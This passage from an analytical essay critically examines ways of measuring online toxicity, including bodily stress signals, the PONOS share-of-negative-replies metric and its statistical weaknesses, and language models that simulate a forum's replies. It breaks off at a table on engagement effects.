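For "Useless as ever, Ben", the matched message might be "Lost you again, Ben", sent by the same person in the same chat. Each reader would see both messages in random order, with enough time between them for the signal to settle, or would see only one, chosen at random. Skin conductance and brain potentials respond fast enough to compare single messages, but they respond strongly to attention. Cortisol is less sensitive to momentary attention, but it responds so slowly that people would have to read one message and then wait 20 minutes.

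Such comparisons also need many readers. Suppose the insulting version raises skin conductance by an average of 0.3 standard deviations, measured on the difference between each reader's two responses. By the usual formula, a researcher needs about 90 readers for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Measuring 1,000 comments this way, with two versions of each, would take 1,000 × 90 × 2 = 180,000 readings. At 135 readings per 45-minute session, roughly the pace in the meme study, that is about 1,000 hours of laboratory time. A large company could afford this, but it would learn only the rough average response to each comment among the kind of people who volunteer for experiments.

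The problem is worse when the audience is a single person, which Berezin and colleagues' definition allows, because one reading from one person is very noisy. Averaging repeated measurements would normally reduce the noise, but repetition changes the response. Struiksma and colleagues found that skin conductance fell steadily over the session for every kind of statement. A researcher may be able to show that a message is stressful on average for newcomers to a workplace, but would struggle to show that it caused a particular trainee a stress of 0.6.

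### The cost in privacy

Smartwatches make it technically possible to measure the real audience instead of relying on volunteers. But a platform that matched users' heartbeats with what they were reading could also learn which political messages alarm them, whose photographs excite them and perhaps whether they have a heart condition. People can't easily withhold these reactions the way they can decline to answer a question about their feelings. An employer who checked the team chat for toxicity this way would also learn which employees are afraid of their manager.

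Berezin and colleagues warn that their framework could serve as an excuse for intrusive surveillance, and say they don't intend it for continuous monitoring. They recommend collecting as little data as possible and reporting which signals a system uses and whose perspective they represent. Limiting data collection is sensible, but it makes stress harder to measure well, because attributing stress to a message requires a baseline for the reader and a record of what else was happening at the time. Making protection depend on such data could also be unfair, since a target of abuse who refused to wear a sensor would have no measured stress to point to. Berezin and colleagues do say, however, that a system should treat missing evidence as uncertainty, not as a sign that there was no stress.

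Paid volunteers who give informed consent are a much better option. They could help test whether a cheaper measure tracks stress at all, which requires far fewer messages than labelling a whole dataset. For large-scale use, Berezin and colleagues suggest behavioural signs of stress, such as the tone of people's replies, which platforms already record.

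## Does the share of negative replies measure toxicity?

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi's cheap alternative to bodily measurements is PONOS, the Proportion Of Negative Observed Sentiments. To calculate it, a researcher sorts the replies to a message into negative, neutral and positive ones, and then divides:

PONOS = number of negative replies / number of all replies

A message with three negative replies out of four has a PONOS of 0.75. Calculating this doesn't require anyone to wear a sensor or decide whether the message itself is rude. But PONOS measures toxicity only if people stressed by a breach of norms usually reply negatively and if people seldom reply negatively for other reasons.

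### Four scores for the same ten replies

PONOS has three variants. Net PONOS subtracts the positive replies from the negative ones before dividing, so it runs from −1 to 1. Weighted PONOS counts some replies more than others, for instance those with more upvotes. Early PONOS uses only the first replies, so that a moderator doesn't have to wait for the whole discussion.

Suppose someone writes "Cyclists should have to pass a test" in a city's forum and gets ten replies, of which six are negative, two neutral and two positive. Each reply is weighted by its upvotes, including the one its writer gives it.

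| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | neg. | neg. | neg. | neutral | neg. | pos. | neg. | pos. | neutral | neg. |
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| PONOS | 6 / 10 | 0.60 |
| Net PONOS | (6 − 2) / 10 | 0.40 |
| Weighted PONOS | 10 / 40 | 0.25 |
| Early PONOS, first five replies | 4 / 5 | 0.80 |

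The post looks quite toxic on the early score but fairly popular on the weighted one. Weighting by upvotes helps include people who read the thread but never write. But two popular replies hold 25 of the 40 points here, so the weighted score is about as noisy as one based on four or five equally weighted replies.

Net PONOS is 0.6 for a post with six negative and four neutral replies and 0.2 for one with six negative and four positive replies, while plain PONOS is 0.6 for both. Net PONOS is therefore a better measure of popularity but probably a worse measure of harm, because approval from four people doesn't make a message less hurtful to the other six.

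### Sampling error

A few replies are a small sample of the people who might have replied. If *p* is the share of all potential repliers who would reply negatively, and *n* is the number of replies, the standard error (roughly, the typical distance between the score and *p*) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For *p* = 0.5 it is:

| Replies | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.07 |

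With two replies, PONOS can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and a message that divides its audience equally has a one in four chance of scoring 1. With five replies, such a message still has a 19% chance of scoring 0.8 or more. A list of the most toxic messages by PONOS will therefore contain many that rank high only because they had few replies. A message with no replies has no PONOS, which is different from a PONOS of zero.

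The first 2025 version of *Redefining Toxicity* contains the figure "0.5±0.25". A single "±" for messages with different numbers of replies can at most describe a range of scores across messages, not the sampling error of each score, which depends on the number of replies. At a share of 0.5, the standard error is 0.25 only for a message with exactly four replies. The range across messages could stay just as wide if every message had a thousand replies, because people react differently to different messages.

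The formula also assumes that people reply independently, but in a public thread they can see each other's replies. In one experiment in *Perceived Shared Condemnation Intensifies Punitive Moral Emotions*, participants learned either that most earlier participants had condemned a moral violation or that most had not. Believing that others condemned it increased their outrage.

Even a small correlation between replies can greatly increase the standard error. If the correlation between any two replies is 0.1, the variance for 50 replies is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large as if replies were independent, and the standard error rises from 0.07 to 0.17. Adding more replies would not bring it below about 0.16. Early PONOS can also influence its own apparent accuracy, because if the first few people happen to be hostile, they may make later replies more hostile too, and the finished thread will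 then seem to confirm the early score.

### Who decides that a reply is negative?

Berezin and colleagues had people label 273 replies to 56 messages from r/BlackPeopleTwitter, a Reddit forum where people share and discuss tweets, mostly by Black users. They recruited 11 Black American raters and kept four, whose agreement had a kappa of 0.48.

The agreement of 0.48 on whether replies are negative is no better than other researchers have got by asking about toxicity directly. For example, the raters of Fuchs and colleagues' Twitch messages reached 0.55. The gap means little because the texts differ, but there is no sign that people agree more easily on whether a reply is negative than on whether a message is toxic. If the team dropped some of the other seven raters for disagreeing too often, 0.48 is also higher than an unselected group would reach.

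Choosing raters who were likely to know the community's language was sensible. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked people to identify the emotions in strangers' social media posts and compared their answers with the writers' own labels. Raters who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better than raters who differed on at least two of the three, with an average F1 of 0.32 against 0.28. Replies on a humorous forum may be especially hard for outsiders to interpret, because "I hate you for this" is often praise for a good joke and "Great point" may be sarcastic.

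PONOS therefore still depends on raters' judgement, but they judge the replies instead of the message. This is some improvement, because the people who replied belong to the message's audience and know things about the conversation that a hired rater doesn't. But the rater still has to understand the replies, which often takes the same knowledge of the community as understanding the message.

Raters can't read every reply on a large platform, so a model has to classify most of them. The best model that Berezin and colleagues tested reached an F1 of 0.78. A model that found 78% of the negative replies and wrongly counted 22% of the others as negative would also have an F1 of 0.78 if half of the replies were negative. With that model, a message with only negative replies would get a PONOS score of 0.78 on average, and one with none would get 0.22. Two messages with true shares of 0.2 and 0.8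 would average 0.33 and 0.67. Collecting more replies would reduce the random error but not correct this bias.

If the model makes these errors equally often everywhere, it shrinks the differences between messages but usually keeps their order. The errors distort the results more if their rate varies between communities. A model that often mistakes one forum's affectionate insults for hostility would make all of that forum's messages look more toxic, much as Perspective did with African-American English.

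### Disagreement is not toxicity

The raters distinguished replies that condemned a comment from replies that condemned its subject. If someone posts that a landlord has evicted a family at Christmas, and everybody replies "What a horrible man", they are condemning the landlord. A measure that ignored this difference would make news of an injustice look toxic.

Under the prompt, the language model counts disagreement, critique and complaint as negative, so "I think rents would go up" and "You're disgusting" each count as one negative reply. As the model computes it, PONOS is therefore closer to a measure of how many people object to a message, for whatever reason.

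One post in Berezin and colleagues' material said that companies should not pay employees in proportion to profit, and it received the maximum score. This is an ordinary opinion that many economists and quite a few employees hold, since pay tied to profits falls when profits do. Some people on the forum may have found the post contemptuous of workers and perhaps felt that it broke a norm. But it would have received the same score if everyone had politely explained why they disagreed.

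PONOS has no separate term for norm violation, so it can't distinguish these cases and is incomplete by the CSF's rule. Berezin and colleagues seem to have recognised the danger, because they warn in the 2026 framework against mistaking majority disapproval for toxicity.

One way to repair the measure is to count only replies that object to how the author spoke or treated someone. If two of the six negative replies to the post about cyclists say "Don't talk about people like that" and the other four argue about road safety, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.2. Raters would then have to decide what kind of objection each reply makes, which is probably harder than deciding whether it is negative. Some replies also object to both the claim and the author's conduct, as in "That's wrong and you should be ashamed."

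The other repair uses PONOS as an estimate of stress and multiplies it by a separate estimate of norm violation. If an existing detector scored the post about pay at 0.05 for norm violation, its toxicity would be at most 0.05, even if every reply were negative. However, negative replies are weak evidence of stress. People who enjoy arguing may write most of them, and a reader who isn't upset may still reply "That's out of line" because the message broke a norm. In that case the norm violation raises both factors, so the product counts it twice.

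### Readers who don't reply

A score based on replies leaves out everyone who reads a message without replying. This matters because how people feel about a message often affects whether they reply, so those who reply may not be typical of the audience. Suppose 1,000 people read each of two messages, and each message upsets 100 of them.

| | First message | Second message |
|---|---|---|
| Upset readers who reply, all negatively | 20 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
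| Other readers who reply, none negatively | 18 of 900 | 36 of 900 |
| PONOS | 20 / 38 = 0.53 | 1 / 37 = 0.03 |

The first message might be a clumsy remark that people feel free to criticise, and the second a threat from someone they fear. Both upset a tenth of their readers, but PONOS is about 19 times as high for the first. Having more readers wouldn't remove this imbalance.

In *Twitter Users' Behavioral Response to Toxic Replies*, Aleksandric, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2022) collected about 79,800 Twitter conversations and tracked the users who started them for nine weeks. Users who received toxic replies were more likely than others to keep taking part in the conversation, to reply toxically themselves, and to unfollow the people who had attacked them. An angry reply raises the abusive tweet's PONOS, but unfollowing without replying doesn't.

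That study gives PONOS some support, because it found that attacks make people more likely to answer. But victims with verified accounts were less likely to take part in the conversation or to reply with toxic comments. Verified users on Twitter in 2021 were often public figures, so PONOS may miss more of the abuse directed at politicians and journalists.

Aleksandric and colleagues also found that replies were more likely to disappear from conversations where a larger share of the replies to replies was toxic. A researcher who collects a thread a month later may therefore miss replies from the most toxic conversations. If the missing replies were mostly angry, the PONOS of the message they answered will be too low.

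### Do people's words reveal their distress?

Even when people do answer, their words may not show how they feel. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (Aleksandric, Pankaj and colleagues, 2023), a second study of the same Twitter sample, examined what people who posted the opening tweets wrote in the rest of the conversation. It matched users who received toxic replies with similar users who did not, and used a program to calculate the percentage of their words related to each emotion. Those who received toxic replies used a higher percentage of words related to anger, sadness and anxiety.

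This is the kind of link that PONOS needs, but the evidence for it has several weaknesses:

- A count of emotional words can't distinguish "I'm worried" from "I'm not worried", and someone who is very upset may write only "ok".
- The main comparison averages each author's emotions over the whole conversation, including tweets written before the first toxic reply. Some authors may have attracted abuse by being angry. The analysis took account of the emotions in the opening tweet, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.
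- The team used Perspective to decide which replies were toxic. It matched their own labels for 95% of a sample of 943 tweets, but 93.2% of these were not toxic, so a program that never flagged anything would have done almost as well.

PONOS is also supposed to measure how toxic a message is. Among authors who had received at least one toxic reply, those with a larger share of toxic replies expressed more sadness, but not significantly more anger or anxiety. Anger in particular seems to indicate that an attack happened, but not how bad it was. This is a problem for PONOS, because angry people are presumably more likely than sad ones to write a reply that a model recognises as negative.

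Li and colleagues tested more directly whether anyone can infer writers' feelings from their posts. They had 123 people submit 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions in each, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six human raters and five language models then marked the emotions in the same posts. Agreement with the writers ranged from a kappa of 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The models did better than the human raters overall, but only 38% of the emotions they named matched the writers' labels, and they missed half of the emotions the writers had marked.

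These figures probably understate how well a current model would classify replies, because the models dated from 2024 and sorting replies into negative, neutral and positive is much easier than choosing among 28 categories. But the writers had marked the emotions they thought their posts *expressed*, and what they felt may have been even harder to infer. Li and colleagues consider outside raters suitable for tasks that benefit from a range of perceptions, including toxicity detection, but unsuitable for establishing what a writer privately feels. By that standard, outside raters are suitable for PONOS if it measures disapproval, but not if it measures stress.

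To test PONOS well, researchers would ask a message's readers, including those who didn't reply, how upset they were and compare their answers with the score. Neither of these studies of emotion did this. Aleksandric and colleagues had the replies but no reports from the people who wrote them. Li and colleagues had reports from writers, but about posts in general rather than responses to hurtful messages.

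### When the replies are the abuse

Under PONOS, negative replies count as evidence that the message they answer is toxic. In an organised attack, this can make the victim's message score as more toxic than the attackers' insults. Suppose a woman posts that she has started a job as a programmer, and one of the first ten replies is unfriendly. Her post has a PONOS of 0.1. A hostile group then finds it, and 40 of its members reply with insults. Now 41 of the 50 replies are negative, so her harmless post has a PONOS of 0.82. The insults may get no replies, which leaves them without a score, or only approving replies from other attackers, which gives them a score of zero.

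The usual safeguard against noise makes this worse. With 50 replies, the standard error is only about 0.05, so the estimate seems precise, but the formula treats 40 coordinated accounts as 40 independent opinions. Early PONOS is even easier to manipulate, since five people who reply quickly can decide the score. Weighting replies by upvotes might help if bystanders defend the woman, but the attackers can vote too.

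Public shaming is a similar case, except that nobody needs to organise it and the original message may have broken a norm. Chen, Dunn and colleagues (2025) note in *Audience Responses to Online Public Shaming in Online Environments* that such incidents can have devastating consequences for the person shamed. If a thoughtless joke draws 5,000 furious replies, a high PONOS correctly reflects that people object to it. But the person who made the joke may suffer most of the stress in the thread, and a moderator who acted on the score alone would punish that person and leave the abusive replies in place.

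A platform can reduce these errors by counting only replies from accounts that were active in the community before the message appeared, or by giving less weight to sudden bursts of similar replies. It should also check whether the replies are themselves toxic. PONOS can't score a reply that has no replies of its own, so the platform would need another detector.

### Communities that applaud abuse

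The opposite error occurs when a community likes abuse. In a forum devoted to mocking immigrants, an insult to immigrants may get 20 approving replies and a PONOS of zero. Berezin and colleagues could say this score is correct for that audience, which sees no violation and feels no stress. But reporting it as the message's toxicity without naming the audience would be misleading. A platform that used the score to choose which forums to inspect would miss this one.

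Approval can be a poor guide to toxicity even in communities that aren't extreme. *The Language of Approval* (2025) examined which features of a Reddit post predict that its score, based on upvotes and downvotes, will be in the top quarter. Across 100 forums, a higher toxicity score from a text model lowered the odds by only about 5%, which would reduce an average post's chance from 25% to about 24%.

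If the text model is right, the result means that communities barely punish toxicity, so their reactions are a bad measure of it. Berezin and colleagues could answer that the model flags a lot of language these communities find harmless, and that their reactions are the better measure. An average over 100 forums could also hide strong effects in opposite directions. And PONOS is based on replies, not votes, so it might track the text model's scores more closely than votes do.

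### The case for using it anyway

PONOS has three advantages over a detector like Perspective. A user who asks why a post scored 0.8 can read the ten replies and count the negative ones, but can't check a neural network's score that way. PONOS also reflects each group's norms without anyone having to write them down. If Ana's teasing gets friendly replies in one chat and shocked ones in another, its score will differ between the two. Finally, PONOS takes little effort to compute, since the replies already exist and a sentiment model can sort thousands of them.

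Berezin and colleagues also offered it as an advisory signal, not as automatic grounds for removing a post. Many of the objections matter much less for that use. If every reply to the post about pay is negative, a moderator can read a few, see that people are arguing about wages, and move on within a minute.

Moderators already work with comparable signals in research prototypes. The tool in *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025) shows Reddit moderators a prediction of how well the community will receive each post or comment, in five bands from "Highly undesirable" to "Highly desirable". It also shows how a post's comments were scored. The study describes the prediction as a "noisy decision signal rather than ground truth" and looks at how moderators combine it with their own judgement. But the tool helps moderators find good contributions to encourage, and mistakenly encouraging a dull comment does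 less damage than deleting a fair one.

Human review is better at correcting false alarms than at finding missed toxicity. If moderators look only at messages with a high PONOS, they will catch the mistake about the post on pay but never see the threat that nobody dared to answer. A platform would therefore have to keep user reports and text detectors alongside PONOS.

It would also help to show moderators the count, such as "4 of 5 replies are negative", instead of "toxicity 0.8". They could then see what happened and how little evidence there is. The 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method, a standard one) for 4 out of 5 runs from 0.38 to 0.96, compared with 0.67 to 0.89 for 40 out of 50, and even these intervals assume that replies are independent.

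By the time a message has 50 replies, hundreds or thousands of people may have read it. PONOS can at best show that a message has already been received badly, so Berezin and colleagues also trained models to predict PONOS before anyone has replied.

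## Can models learn to predict a community's reaction?

A model that predicts PONOS from a comment's text would let moderators act before anyone replies. It would also score messages that never get a reply. Berezin and colleagues outlined how to train such a model in 2023, before they defined PONOS.

### The training plan of 2023

Their plan has three steps:

1. Take a large language model and train it further (*fine-tune* it) on texts from one fixed context, such as one period, region or social group. Their example is British literature of the 17th century.
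2. Use the tuned model to find passages where somebody breaks a norm, by looking for the negative reactions that follow. A few hand-written examples may help the model with this.
3. Extract the norms that people broke, and label them.

A servant in 17th-century England who called his master "thou" was insulting him, because people used the word for inferiors and close friends. A modern toxicity detector would not flag the word. But if the master answers "Do you 'thou' me, sir?", a model trained on a lot of text from the period could recognise the answer as angry and infer the rule behind it. Berezin and colleagues expect this to work because people who respond to a violation usually want to change the violator's behaviour and strengthen the norm, so their responses often reveal the norm.

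The plan builds on work by Chandrasekharan and colleagues, who used language models to analyse 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 top Reddit forums had removed. The plan instead uses audience reactions, which suit a definition based on effects much better than moderators' decisions do. But a forum where real people answer each other is a more suitable source of reactions than literature, because a playwright invents the characters' reactions and only a small part of the population wrote books.

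### Simulating the replies of one forum

For their 2025 experiment, Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi collected 401,931 posts and 15.9 million comments from r/BlackPeopleTwitter. Using a single forum follows the first step of the plan, since its members share at least some norms. For the second step, they used a language model to sort the replies and then calculated PONOS. The experiment did not include the third step, so the trained models predict that people will object but not which norm they will appeal to.

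They tried two ways of predicting PONOS. One is direct regression, in which a model receives a comment's text and outputs a number. If the comment's actual PONOS is 0.75 and the model outputs 0.55, training adjusts the model to reduce that error. The trained model gives the same words the same score every time. It could learn that "Useless as ever" usually gets laughs in Ana's team, but not that a trainee joined this morning.

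The other method simulates the audience. Berezin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 70B, a large language model from Meta, to write replies like those of the forum's members. For each new comment, it writes five likely replies, and a second model classifies them. The predicted PONOS is the share of replies classified as negative.

Suppose someone comments "A wedding shouldn't cost more than your car", and the model writes these five replies:

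| Simulated reply | Class |
|---|---|
| "Tell that to my mother" | neutral |
| "Let people enjoy their own day" | negative |
| "Louder, for my fiancé in the back" | positive |
| "Nobody was going to invite you anyway" | negative |
| "You haven't seen my car" | neutral |

Two of the five replies are negative, so the predicted PONOS is 0.4. If the model had written another complaint instead of the joke about the car, the prediction would have been 0.6. Five replies allow only the scores 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the prediction for a comment whose actual PONOS is 0.5 will be off by at least 0.1.

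This matters because Berezin and colleagues classified a comment as toxic or not by whether it scored above or below 0.5. Suppose 40% of the forum members who might reply to the wedding comment would reply negatively, and the model imitates them perfectly. At least three of the model's five replies would still be negative 32% of the time, and the comment would be wrongly classified as toxic. With 25 replies, the risk would fall to 15%, but the model would need roughly five times as much computing.

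An advantage of the method is that a moderator can read the simulated replies to see why a comment scored high. But a moderator who removed the comment because of those replies would be acting on complaints that a program made up, and the comment's author could reasonably object that no real person had complained.

### The results and the standard detectors

Berezin and colleagues compared their models with three widely used detectors. They also ran an ablation, a test in which researchers remove parts of a system to see how much worse it performs.

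| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, fine-tuned, five replies | 0.69 |
| Small text model, fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Cut-down versions of the large system | 0.42, 0.42 and 0.27 |
| Perspective API, Detoxify and OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.33 to 0.35 |

None of the cut-down versions did as well as the small text model, so Llama 3's size alone can't explain the result. Training on the forum's reactions seems to matter more. The small model, which had this training but wrote no replies, beat the standard detectors by about 0.25. Simulating replies with a much larger model added another 0.10.

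The test measured how well each system predicts negative replies, which the standard detectors weren't built to do, so the results don't show that the tuned models are twice as good at detecting toxicity. Suppose that of 100 comments, 40 get mostly negative replies, 10 are rude, and 8 are both. A detector that flagged exactly the 10 rude comments would make no mistakes about rudeness, but on this test it would have a precision of 0.80, a recall of 0.20, and an F1 of only 0.32. A perfect predictor of negative replies would also score only 0.32 at finding rude comments, because F1 stays the same when the predictions and the correct answers are swapped.

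Image detectors also perform worse when the target changes. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) worked with disability experts to write guidelines on harmful images for two communities, people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision. General-purpose toxicity detection reaches an F1 of about 0.9 by its own standards, but large vision-language models and existing detectors reached only 0.32 and 0.37 on 2,400 generated images judged by the new guidelines.

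However, the standard text detectors can also do badly on a target much closer to their own. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested them against toxicity labels for Reddit discussions of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. Perspective had an F1 of 0.30 and OpenAI's tool 0.09, while the language model DeepSeek-V3, used as a detector, reached 0.64. The low scores are partly due to how few of the comments were toxic, about 4% judging by the reported error rates. A high F1 is harder to reach when positive cases are rare, though DeepSeek-V3 did far better on the same comments.

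The low scores in the 2025 experiment therefore probably come from both the different target and real weaknesses in the detectors, but the experiment can't separate the two causes. It also provides no evidence that PONOS tracks harm more closely than a toxicity label does, because nobody measured whether the comments had harmed anyone.

### How much depends on the cut at 0.5

The large model's lead over simpler methods almost disappears when the test uses the PONOS scores themselves. Its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, was 0.042, compared with 0.046 for simple regression. Taking square roots gives typical errors of 0.20 and 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

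Two methods can have equal errors and very different F1 values, as four invented comments show:

| Comment | Actual PONOS | Simulated replies | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Each method is exactly right on one comment and off by 0.2 on the other three, so both have a mean squared error of 0.03. With the cut at 0.5, comments A and B are toxic. The simulated replies identify both, for an F1 of 1, while the regression finds only A, for an F1 of 0.67. Lowering the cut to 0.3 makes comment C toxic as well and gives the regression the higher F1, although no prediction has changed. The simulated replies now miss C and score 0.80, while the regression flags all four comments and scores 0.86.

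A fixed cutoff is especially likely to hurt a regression model's results. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts values near the average when it is unsure. If the average is a little below 0.5, many uncertain comments will fall just under the cutoff. Researchers can often fix this by using a separate set of comments to choose a lower cutoff, such as 0.4. Doing so might also close some of the gap between 0.59 and 0.69.

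Neither method predicts individual scores very well. If the 0.25 in "0.5±0.25" in the first 2025 version is the standard deviation of the scores, always predicting the average would give a mean squared error of 0.0625. Regression would then reduce this error by about a quarter, and the large model by about a third.

The large model may imitate the forum better than its reported error suggests, because five replies are a small sample. Even a perfect imitation of the audience, drawing five independent replies, would have a mean squared error of 0.05 for a comment that half of its repliers dislike, and 0.032 for one that a fifth dislike. The reported 0.042 lies between these values. Having the model write more replies per comment would be an easy way to find out how much of the error is due to chance.

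### Swearing in the misses and false alarms

Berezin and colleagues also examined comments whose predicted toxicity differed greatly from the forum's reaction. Profanity appeared in 4% of the comments that people received badly despite a low score, and in 62% of those that people didn't mind despite a high score.

The obvious explanation is that the scores depended too much on swear words. A member who praises a comedian with a string of obscenities, or greets another member with a reclaimed racial slur, may get a high score but a friendly reply. This agrees with Menini and colleagues' finding that raters who read tweets in their thread rely much less on swearing. The strength of the pattern also depends on how common swearing is in the forum. If 20% of all its comments contain profanity, the 62% among false alarms is about three times the usual share. If the forum's usual share is 60%, the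 false alarms are typical and only the misses are unusual.

The misses are harder to interpret. Some may be contemptuous remarks in clean language, which a text detector should catch. Others may resemble the post against tying pay to profit, which got the maximum PONOS for what looks like an ordinary opinion. A detector that gave that post a low score would be counted as missing a toxic comment, though many people would say it was right. Someone would have to read the misses and separate the insults from the unpopular opinions before deciding whether the detector or PONOS had failed.

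### Forecasting hostile replies

Other researchers have tried to forecast hostile replies without treating them as a measure of toxicity. Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues (2025), in *Will I Get Hate Speech?*, trained models to predict how many abusive replies a tweet would receive, using only what is known when its author posts it. The tweet's content predicted the number well, and adding information about the author's identity did not improve the predictions.

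This result is encouraging for predicting PONOS from text, but it doesn't show that people react the same way regardless of who is speaking. A tweet's wording often reveals a good deal about its author, as in "my first week as the only woman on the team", so the account details may have added little new information. A model could also be good at predicting the number of abusive replies and poor at predicting PONOS, which is a share. Fifty abusive replies out of 5,000 are 1%, while five out of six are 83%.

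Alharthi and colleagues also want to use the forecast to warn authors that they may be attacked, so that they can prepare or rephrase the message. Under PONOS, the same forecast would count against the author, as the insults counted against the woman who announced her new job as a programmer.

An earlier study of Twitter threads by Dahiya and colleagues, summarised by Alharthi and colleagues, suggests this problem is common. Its forecasts of how hateful replies would be correlated at 0.67 with the actual values, compared with 0.56 for the best older method. It also found that the hatefulness of replies isn't necessarily linked to the tone of the tweet they answer. This is a good reason to study replies separately from the text, and also not to treat hateful replies as evidence that a tweet was hateful. The two Twitter studies are compatible because content includes topic as well as tone,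 so a calm tweet about abortion may attract more hatred than a rude one about football.

A model can also make predictions without using the text. *Predictively Combatting Toxicity in Health-related Online Discussions through Machine Learning* (2025) predicts how toxic a user will be when discussing COVID in a Reddit community that is new to them. It uses the kind of method that recommends films, based on the idea that people who behaved alike in some communities will probably behave alike in others. A similar method might help predict who will respond badly to a message, which an average for a whole forum can't show.

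### Do simulated communities react like real ones?

Like PONOS, other methods simulate people's replies to make forecasts. *Before the Outrage* (2025), a survey of research on predicting antisocial behaviour, lists work by Zhang, McKeown and Muresan that forecasts when conversations will go wrong by generating possible continuations. These forecasts are useful only if the simulated people behave like the real ones.

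In *Handle with CARE*, Wen, Lim and Ma (2026) tested whether language models could predict the reactions of 207 Reddit communities. They collected 9,947 popular comments on 2,166 news articles about COVID from 2020, then had two successive versions of Google's Gemini write one comment per article under three conditions. The prompt either left out the community's name, gave the name, or gave the name along with the community's description of itself and an instruction to reason step by step. Another language model, GPT-5, labelled the tone of the real and simulated comments.

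Information about the community helped the newer Gemini considerably in reproducing general differences, such as which communities tend to be more negative. It helped much less with individual articles. In every condition, the simulated comment had the same attitude as the real ones (positive, negative, or neutral or mixed) in 59% to 63% of cases. Across articles, the correlation between simulated and real attitudes was between 0.13 and 0.34.

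For comparison, Wen and colleagues used the most upvoted real comment as a prediction. Its attitude matched the right answer in 68% of cases, with a correlation of 0.57, even though that answer was partly based on the comment itself. Real communities are divided, so no single comment can represent them well. Five simulated replies should do somewhat better than one, but only if the model's mistakes differ from reply to reply.

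A simulation can reproduce how often a community is sarcastic without matching the tone of individual comments. About 22% of the real comments were sarcastic, compared with 37% of those the older Gemini wrote when it didn't know the community. With the full instructions, Gemini's share fell to 22%, but its comments matched the tone of a real comment in 31% of cases, down from 36%. That may be good enough for a researcher comparing whole communities, but a moderator has to judge one message at a time.

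Both Gemini models were also too negative about news that people had received neutrally or well. For news that people had received badly, their average error was close to zero. A model that responded negatively to everything would produce much the same pattern. If such a model were used to predict PONOS, it would score harmless comments too high. *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026) likewise found that, with both kinds of prompt it tested, generated Reddit comments were angrier and less joyful than the real comments they were meant to imitate.

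Simulated users are not always too hostile, however. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated technology forum with Voat, a website similar to Reddit. Average toxicity scores were:

| | Simulation | Voat |
|---|---|---|
| Opening posts | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Comments | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| All messages | 0.143 | 0.119 |

The simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as the real ones, but the simulated comments were slightly less toxic. Voat's users may have written ruder comments to each other than a language model tends to generate. If so, a simulation could underestimate PONOS in the most hostile communities and overestimate it in friendly ones, which would make communities look more alike than they are.

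Berezin and colleagues may have avoided some of these errors because they fine-tuned their model on millions of comments from the forum it had to imitate, whereas Wen and colleagues only described each community in the prompt. The F1 of 0.69 suggests that the tuning helped a lot, but it doesn't rule out errors that affect both the actual and predicted scores. If the same classifier sorts the real and simulated replies, and it mistakes affectionate insults for hostility, the actual and predicted PONOS will both be too high, and their agreement will be counted as a success.

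### What a fair comparison would need

A test against PONOS favours models trained on replies, just as a test against toxicity labels favours detectors trained on labels. To compare the two fairly, researchers need to test both against an outcome based on neither PONOS nor toxicity labels.

Better toxicity labels would not be enough to predict a community's reaction. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) collected 40,000 judgements from people with diverse identities on 6,800 social media posts, and added conversations around the posts. Standard detectors did poorly on the posts alone and even worse with the conversations included. The judgements are probably more informative than those of raters who know nothing about the groups concerned, but they are still opinions on whether a post is toxic, and the detectors try to predict those opinions. The conversations were also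 written by a language model.

Readers' own reports of distress, which researchers need anyway to test PONOS well, would be a better outcome to predict. Researchers would have to include messages that nobody answered. They should train each system on the same number of reports and tune its threshold separately, since much of the advantage in the 2025 experiment came from training on the outcome being predicted. They should also publish the F1 of a program that flags everything, because how good an F1 is depends on the share of messages that are upsetting. That program's F1 would be 0.67 if half of the messages were upsetting and 0.33 if a fifth were.

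The most useful result would be how well a text detector's score and predicted PONOS together predict readers' distress. If each explained 20% of the variation alone and both together explained 35%, they would be measuring mostly different things, and a platform should use both. If together they explained only 21%, the platform could choose whichever is cheaper.

Collecting such reports for thousands of messages would be expensive, but platforms already record whether people keep posting after they receive a hostile message. Jigsaw's raters only guessed who would leave, so these records of who actually left would provide a new test for the standard detectors as well as for PONOS.

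## Does toxic text make people leave a discussion?

Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Studies have found that readers on some sites spend slightly more time there, on average, when they see toxic posts, but people who receive toxic comments tend to become less active.

### Hiding toxic posts from readers

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from the summer of 2022. The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension. The recruitment materials never mentioned toxicity. For two weeks the extension only recorded what participants saw and did on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the next six weeks, for 391 participants chosen at random, it also hid all text that Detoxify scored above 0.3.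 This removed about 7% of posts and comments and cut the average toxicity score of what these participants saw by 73%.

If toxic comments drive readers away, hiding them should keep people on a site longer. The opposite happened:

| Change per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
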